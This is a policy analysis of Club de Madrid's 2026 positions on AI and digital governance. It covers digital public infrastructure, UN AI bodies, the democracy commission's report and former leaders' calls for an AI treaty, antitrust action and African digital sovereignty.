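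In recommendation 21, the members encourage states to pursue verifiable ways of reducing risk and building confidence, including arms control and norms for military uses of AI, arguing that even hostile powers share an interest in them. They do not name a specific norm, but one candidate would be a commitment to keep people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Verification would be hard because a state can change or copy software without any visible trace, whereas inspectors can count missiles.

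### From the expert paper to the final text

A national digital identity system is an example of what would need protecting from private enclosure. Suppose a government hires a foreign company to register every adult's fingerprints and issue identity numbers. Banks, clinics and tax offices then use the system to check people's identities, and each check can record who used which service and when. If the contract gives the company control of the database, or only its equipment can read the files, the government can't easily change supplier. The company might raise its prices, or use the records to build commercial products such as credit scores.

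Under the case study's approach, an accountable public institution would control the data. Open standards would let another company take over the work, and neighbouring countries might share infrastructure and regulators. Open-source software could help, although the evidence is still limited. Biometric Update's *DPGA report examines how digital public goods strengthen identity infrastructure* describes research that Gordon LaForge and Akash Kapur did in the Philippines, Kyrgyzstan and Rwanda, partly to provide more evidence.

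The members kept the demand to prevent private enclosure almost unchanged in recommendation 4, and they included interoperable standards, sovereign agency and sustainable financing in 16(c). But they left out much of what would make the demand practical. They did not adopt the claim that data is the foundational public good, the warning about corporate influence or the proposed digital levy. Their tax recommendation mentions financial transactions and extreme wealth instead. Regional organisations have a central role in the compacts generally, but the members do not propose a regional digital regulator or shared data centres.

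The document would therefore give a minister designing the identity system an aim but no model contract. She would still have to decide who owns the records of each check, how long the system keeps them and what happens when the supplier leaves. Keeping the data in public hands would also make it easier for the government to track people. The members' call for rights and democratic oversight addresses that danger in principle, but an independent regulator or a right to go to court would help someone the system had wrongly excluded more.

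### Who must act, and by when

The members address the technology recommendations mainly to governments, multilateral institutions and regional organisations. They ask nothing directly of AI developers or platform companies, which would be affected only if governments passed laws or changed contracts. None of the four provisions has a deadline. The nearest date in the document, the 2027 G20 meeting of major economies, applies to a separate proposal for a Charter on Global Public Goods. The members invite the Ubuntu Commission, an expert body that South Africa set up during its G20 presidency, and others to study options for the Charter before that meeting.

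Enforcement is similarly weak. In recommendation 2 the members concede that voluntary commitments are not enough, citing the Montreal Protocol. They suggest incentives, support and "proportionate accountability measures" for governments that persistently ignore their commitments. However, they do not say who would judge a breach or what the measures would be, and they do not connect the measures to data or AI. Papandreou and Saraceno had asked for incentives and sanctions to make staying out less attractive. The 2021 draft accord had at least mentioned penalties for companies, though it contradicted itself about their value.

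In their own promises at the end of the document, the members do not mention AI either. They commit to advocacy, to private conversations with serving leaders and to using their influence against excessive concentrations of wealth and power, which could include those held by technology companies.

The document also doesn't mention testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, before release, or the risk of people losing control of them. The 2019 declaration had mentioned AI's "problem of control", and Nemitz had begun his case for a treaty in 2021 with that risk. The document also omits the Imperial Springs forum's call for shared safety principles. The lack of any proposal on testing is a serious omission by the Club's own definition. Careful testing of a powerful model benefits people in every country where it might cause harm, but the developer pays for it and may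 lose time to competitors, so the market is likely to provide too little. "Democratic oversight" could cover such tests, but a government could follow every technology recommendation in the document without testing a single model.

### Existing frameworks instead of new institutions

The Club says the compacts are meant to add content to existing frameworks "rather than establishing new architecture". The proposed Charter would likewise require no new treaty or institution, although willing states could later turn its principles into binding agreements. There are good reasons for this approach, since another institution would need money and members while governments are cutting funds for the existing ones, and it might duplicate their work. But any weaknesses in the existing frameworks would also limit what the compacts and the Charter could achieve.

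The members name one of these, the Global Digital Compact. UN member states adopted it in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wider agreement on international cooperation. South Centre's *Taking Forward Digital Public Infrastructure for the Global South* (2025) says the Compact recognises that digital public infrastructure could help meet the UN's development goals. The Compact also contains commitments on data governance, human rights online and AI. It is a political agreement, so no court or regulator can enforce it against governments or companies.

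The document also refers to "emerging international arrangements" for AI without naming them. These are most likely two bodies that the Compact called for and the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. Neither can license a model, order a test or punish a company. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Their reports can inform policy but can't prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others to compare approaches and discuss cooperation. Its first meeting is scheduled for Geneva in July 2026, weeks after the Club's conference.

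Under a compact, the panel could help choose indicators, such as how many national identity systems allow independent audits, and governments could report their results at the dialogue. Publicity might put some pressure on those that lag behind. The members did not propose this plan, and they do not list the dialogue among the forums for their own advocacy. The General Assembly also limited both bodies to non-military AI, so states would have to pursue the norms in recommendation 21 elsewhere.

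## June to December 2026: the democracy report, joint appeals and members' calls for AI rules

In June 2026 three Club members called for AI policies that differed from the dialogue's joint text and in places went well beyond it. In September a commission that the Club had set up on democracy published its report, with digital technology and AI as one of five themes. Chinchilla sat on the commission, but her own statements in these months were mostly about security and the state of democracy.

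### The Global Commission on Democracy and Multilateralism

The Club formed the Commission in 2025, under Türk, to examine how international cooperation could protect democracy. Club de Madrid's *Global Commission on Democracy and Multilateralism* lists 19 members. George Papandreou, who co-wrote the June policy brief, chaired the Commission. The vice-chairs were Aminata Touré, a former Prime Minister of Senegal, and Kevin Casas-Zamora, who heads International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation supporting democracy. Chinchilla, Türk and Michelle Bachelet, now a vice-president of the Club, were ordinary members. Ten of the 19 have never led a government, among them Elizabeth Cousens, president of the UN Foundation, and Věra Jourová, a former vice-president of the European Commission. The report is a joint text by these 19 people, not a declaration by all the Club's members or Chinchilla's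 own programme.

Three partner organisations led the expert groups that prepared proposals over about a year. International IDEA's group studied the UN, and the European Democracy Hub's group studied regional organisations, including their work on digital rights. The Open Government Partnership, which brings together governments and civic groups, led the group on plurilateral cooperation, or cooperation among a limited number of willing states. Club de Madrid (2025) lists Lea Kaspar of Global Partners Digital among that group's members. Her organisation is the secretariat of the Freedom Online Coalition, in which governments work together on human rights online.

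The Ford Foundation, the Robert Bosch Stiftung and the Swiss foreign ministry supported the project. A Ford vice-president, Martín Abregú, was a commissioner, as was the head of the Open Government Partnership. The Partnership is a coalition of the kind its group examined, so it had an interest in the Commission's advice to invest more in such coalitions. But the group also described their dangers, including duplication, exclusion and weak accountability.

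### The argument for supporting democracy abroad

According to Club de Madrid's summary of the report, the commissioners argue that supporting democracy is a legitimate purpose of international cooperation and that multilateralism needs strong democracies to survive. They start from the fact that many pressures on democracy cross borders. International IDEA's *Putting democracy on the multilateral agenda* lists foreign interference, illicit finance, AI and the growing power of digital platforms as examples. A government may have little control over a foreign company whose software selects which political posts its voters see, and would then need help from other governments.

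Governments that resent outside judgement of their politics will not accept this easily. International IDEA's *Revitalizing Support for Democracy Within the UN System*, a background paper for the Commission, acknowledges that the UN has no explicit mandate to promote democracy, and points to the work UN bodies already do on elections, constitutions, courts and human rights. That work is a good precedent where a government has asked for help, but a weaker one for putting pressure on a government that uses AI against its critics and wants no help.

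Stronger democracy at home does not guarantee cooperation abroad, which weakens the claim that multilateralism needs strong democracies. Voters can choose a government that wants fewer international rules. The United States is a democracy, but it has blocked new judges at the World Trade Organization, which Papandreou and Saraceno cited in June as a failure of cooperation.

### What the commissioners recommend on technology

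The report sets four general directions. The commissioners want democracies to improve people's lives while protecting their rights, international bodies to decide more democratically, and governments to invest in plurilateral cooperation. They also want action against concentrated economic, technological and political power. Their recommendations cover five themes, starting with digital technologies and AI, followed by the rule of law, elections, corruption, and equality and civil rights.

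The Club's summary gives the themes but not the individual recommendations. It shows that the commissioners want governments to cooperate on AI and to limit concentrated technological power, as the Club's members had also demanded in June, but not whether they support a particular law, test or regulator. International IDEA's account is similarly general on public information, and mentions stronger cooperation to protect elections and civic space (people's freedom to organise, speak and protest).

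The plurilateral approach is probably the most useful part for AI policy. According to the Club's summary, small coalitions can develop standards, share information and test solutions when broader agreement isn't possible. A dozen governments could agree on how to label AI-generated political advertising without waiting for the whole UN. The experts wanted these coalitions to work openly, respect international law and give African and other Global South countries a larger role. But a coalition can bind only its own members. If the main AI powers didn't join, the effect of its standards would depend on how much their companies wanted access to the members' markets.

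The commissioners launched the report in New York during the General Assembly's opening debates in September. Norway, Hungary, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom were among the governments that expressed support, and Chinchilla closed the event. The agenda in International IDEA's *High-Level Dialogue of the Global Commission of Democracy and Multilateralism* lists no speaker from the United States or China.

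Türk and Casas-Zamora took the recommendations to Geneva at the end of October. In *Club de Madrid advances Global Commission recommendations through high-level consultations in Geneva*, Betrán (2026) mentions "technological transformation" among the subjects they discussed with UN officials and diplomats. The priorities he reports are the independence of human rights bodies, a larger role for parliaments and civil society, and decent work.

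### Roman's case for a global treaty

Sanjay Puri, president of RegulatingAI, interviewed two Club members for his podcast during the June dialogue. One was Petre Roman, a physicist and former Prime Minister of Romania. EIN Presswire's *Former Romanian PM Petre Roman Calls for Global AI Treaty* (2026), a press release for the podcast, sets out Roman's argument.

Roman began with frontier models that can find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Some companies have voluntarily withheld such models, but he expects others to build similar ones, so withholding them only delays the risk. Since no country can stop AI development alone, he wants a treaty that includes the United States, China and the EU and reduces the risks without slowing useful innovation. The proposal resembles the accord the Club's Policy Lab discussed in 2021, though Roman based his argument on what current models can already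 do.

Roman's reasoning about voluntary restraint is convincing, because one company's caution does not stop the next developer. His comparison with the nuclear age is only partly convincing. Hostile powers did sign nuclear treaties, so rivalry does not rule out an agreement, but an AI treaty would face the same verification problem as the military norms the members proposed in June. The Council of Europe's AI treaty would not meet his concern. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects its exemption of most private-sector activities to limit its effect, and private companies build the models that worry Roman.

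American opposition is a more immediate obstacle. In September Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country would accept no "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). António Guterres had asked for an international framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Cousens, the commissioner from the UN Foundation, was more hopeful, saying in GZERO Media's *Is the world moving toward a global agreement on AI governance?* (2026) that governments are rapidly recognising the need to address AI safety and unequal access. Demand for coordination may be growing in most countries even though the most important one, the United States, refuses it.

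Roman also asked for measures that governments could take without a treaty. He wanted companies to label AI-generated content and disclose more about how they build their models. He thought chatbots tend to give plausible answers rather than true ones, and he cited AI-driven disinformation in Romania's 2024 elections as a warning. He was more worried about the water that data centres use for cooling than about their electricity, and wanted local communities to have a say in where companies build the centres.

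### Balkenende on well-being and corporate power

Puri's other guest was Jan Peter Balkenende, a former Prime Minister of the Netherlands. He wanted human well-being at the centre of AI governance, which in practice meant asking who gains from AI and who loses work or influence because of it. *Former Dutch PM Jan Peter Balkenende Calls for Responsible AI Governance* (Das, 2026) reports that he feared AI could displace workers and leave young people especially uncertain about their future. He thought the companies developing AI should share responsibility for helping people adapt.

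He considered a few AI companies rich and influential enough to rival many states. He recalled that governments had once used antitrust law against dominant firms, and suggested that they might have to rethink regulation and even ownership. He also raised the possibility of new international institutions to oversee AI. He based his warning on the 2008 financial crisis, which happened while he was in office. Regulators had not understood the new financial products well enough to see the danger to the whole system, and he thought the same could happen with AI.

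Balkenende saw a special role for Europe, between the American market-driven model and China's state-led one. He acknowledged the concern that Europe is falling behind and called for more investment in research and innovation. These aims are in some tension, because competitive European AI may require very large companies. Those companies would raise the same problem of concentrated power unless governments applied the antitrust rules to them too.

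### Touré on African digital sovereignty

Touré focused on who controls the technology that Africans use. Abraham (2026), in *L'Afrique est capable de devenir une puissance mondiale en matière d'intelligence artificielle*, reports that at the June dialogue she called for an African strategy of digital sovereignty and described AI as potentially one of the continent's greatest means of economic transformation. Seneweb's *Africa, young and rich, must dominate AI, not suffer it* (2025) covers an earlier speech in South Korea in which she pointed to Africa's young population and similarly advocated a "sovereign and inclusive approach".

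Touré also serves as High Representative of Senegal's president. At the dialogue she called for changes to the taxation of multinational companies and for an African seat on the UN Security Council, according to Gueye (2026) in *Coulisses du Palais*. Her case for digital sovereignty fits a wider complaint that others make the rules African countries live under.

The complaint about AI is well founded, but sovereignty would be expensive. A speaker from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's technology agency, told an online panel of the Club and RegulatingAI that many developing countries lack computing infrastructure, data and skilled people. Esko Aho, a former Prime Minister of Finland, argued on the same panel that smaller and developing economies can gain a lot by using AI in health care, education and public services. EIN Presswire's *RegualtingAI's Sanjay Puri and Club de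 Madrid Lead Global Call* (2026) reports both contributions. Aho's approach would bring benefits sooner, but if the systems come from abroad, it could leave a country with the dependence Touré wants to avoid.

National control also does not guarantee citizens any control. Club de Madrid's *Africa in control of its digital future* adds transparency and digital rights as conditions, and warns that digitalising without governance is risky.

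### Where the three disagree, and the joint text

All three members think the present distribution of power over AI is dangerous, but they disagree about who should have the decisive role. Roman's treaty depends on the United States, China and the EU. If those three wrote it and others signed later, it would repeat the arrangement Touré objects to. It might also restrict access to powerful models, which could protect African infrastructure from attack but also make it harder for African developers to catch up. Balkenende's European path would not necessarily satisfy Touré either, because Senegal would still be relying on foreign suppliers.

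Roman and Balkenende differ less sharply. Roman assumed AI development would continue and wanted to reduce its risks, while Balkenende questioned whether so few companies should own the technology. A treaty on dangerous models could leave those companies as powerful as before, and breaking them up would not prevent a smaller firm from releasing a model that can attack a power grid.

During the online panel, Obiageli Ezekwesili, a commissioner and former Nigerian education minister, suggested a possible compromise in which countries would share a minimum set of global principles and each could make its own rules beyond them. Tarja Halonen, a former President of Finland, preferred to work sector by sector. Ezekwesili's model would allow Touré's strategy, but governments would still have to decide whether to include Roman's limits on dangerous models in the compulsory minimum.

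The Concluding Document of the June dialogue is closest to Balkenende's position, since the members asked governments to address concentrated technological power and supervise platforms more strictly. Touré's concern appears in their references to "sovereign agency" and new sources of dependency. Club de Madrid also encouraged democratic governments to work with a coalition on shared public investment, which Touré's country, Senegal, co-chairs with Colombia and Timor-Leste. The coalition could test its funding model on digital infrastructure. The document does not mention Roman's treaty or his demand for labels on AI-generated content, although the members did ask for trustworthy public information. The treaty is his own proposal and not the Club's, whether the members rejected it or never discussed it.

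### The September appeals and the UN round table

In September, Chinchilla joined nearly 100 former heads of state and government in an appeal for renewed international cooperation. Club de Madrid describes the appeal's themes as dialogue, common principles and collective action on shared problems, and mentions neither AI nor digital technology. A separate letter from Club members that month supported an international panel on inequality, and the Club's descriptions of it don't mention technology either.

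The Club's main AI event at the General Assembly was a round table with RegulatingAI on AI "in the global public interest", which covered who builds, scrutinises and governs AI for the public. The two organisations had also held a round table on democratic AI governance at the previous year's Assembly, when Türk was president, and Club de Madrid lists him among the participants. The 2026 event therefore continued existing work and is poor evidence of a change under Chinchilla.

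María Elena Agüero, the Club's secretary general, also joined the advisory board for the Americas chapter of the Universal AI Awards, which promote responsible and ethical AI.

### The RightsCon protest

Zambia's government cancelled the 2026 meeting of RightsCon, an international conference on human rights and digital technology. A group of organisations then called on the EU and its member states to tell Zambia that the decision was deeply alarming. Club de Madrid included an item about the appeal in its news list on 6 July. The item names only IFEX, a network of free-expression organisations, as a signatory, so it does not show that the Club signed. The list collects articles from many outlets, and including an article does not mean the Club endorses it.

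In September the Club organised a round table on global health with the governments of Spain and Zambia, among others. The Club therefore had contact with the Zambian government, through which its members could have raised the cancellation privately. Cooperation on health does not imply that the Club approved of the cancellation.

### Chinchilla's own statements since July

On 10 July, the Club listed an interview with the magazine *DEF* in which Chinchilla warned that Latin America's institutions were deteriorating quickly. She criticised governments for choosing short-term responses to organised crime instead of dealing with the structural causes of violence. The Club's summary of the interview does not mention technology.

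She returned to security in November, before the eleventh Presidential Dialogue of Grupo IDEA, a group of former Spanish and Latin American leaders with no connection to International IDEA. Pimentel, in *“Aceptación” de gobiernos de “mano dura” pone en entredicho las democracias*, reports Chinchilla's view that public acceptance of "iron fist" governments calls democracy into question. The meeting's theme was how to protect well-being under AI without sacrificing freedom. The organisers chose that theme, and Chinchilla's warning was not a proposal on AI, but the two subjects are related because a frightened public may accept AI surveillance for the same reason it accepts a harsh government.

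Her clearest recent statements on technology therefore remain her remarks on disinformation and digital governance in the June interview.

### The Club's agenda in the autumn

In June the members proposed starting their delivery compacts with health, water and digital public infrastructure. By mid-November the Club had taken up health at the General Assembly and in an appeal on HIV, and water at a joint session in Cairo. Club de Madrid lists no comparable event on digital infrastructure in October or the first half of November. Its other subjects included women in politics and democratic security. On 10 November, *Club de Madrid brings democratic leadership and environmental defenders' voices to COP31* (Betrán, 2026) announced two events at the UN climate conference in Türkiye, on protecting environmental defenders and on their role in climate decisions.
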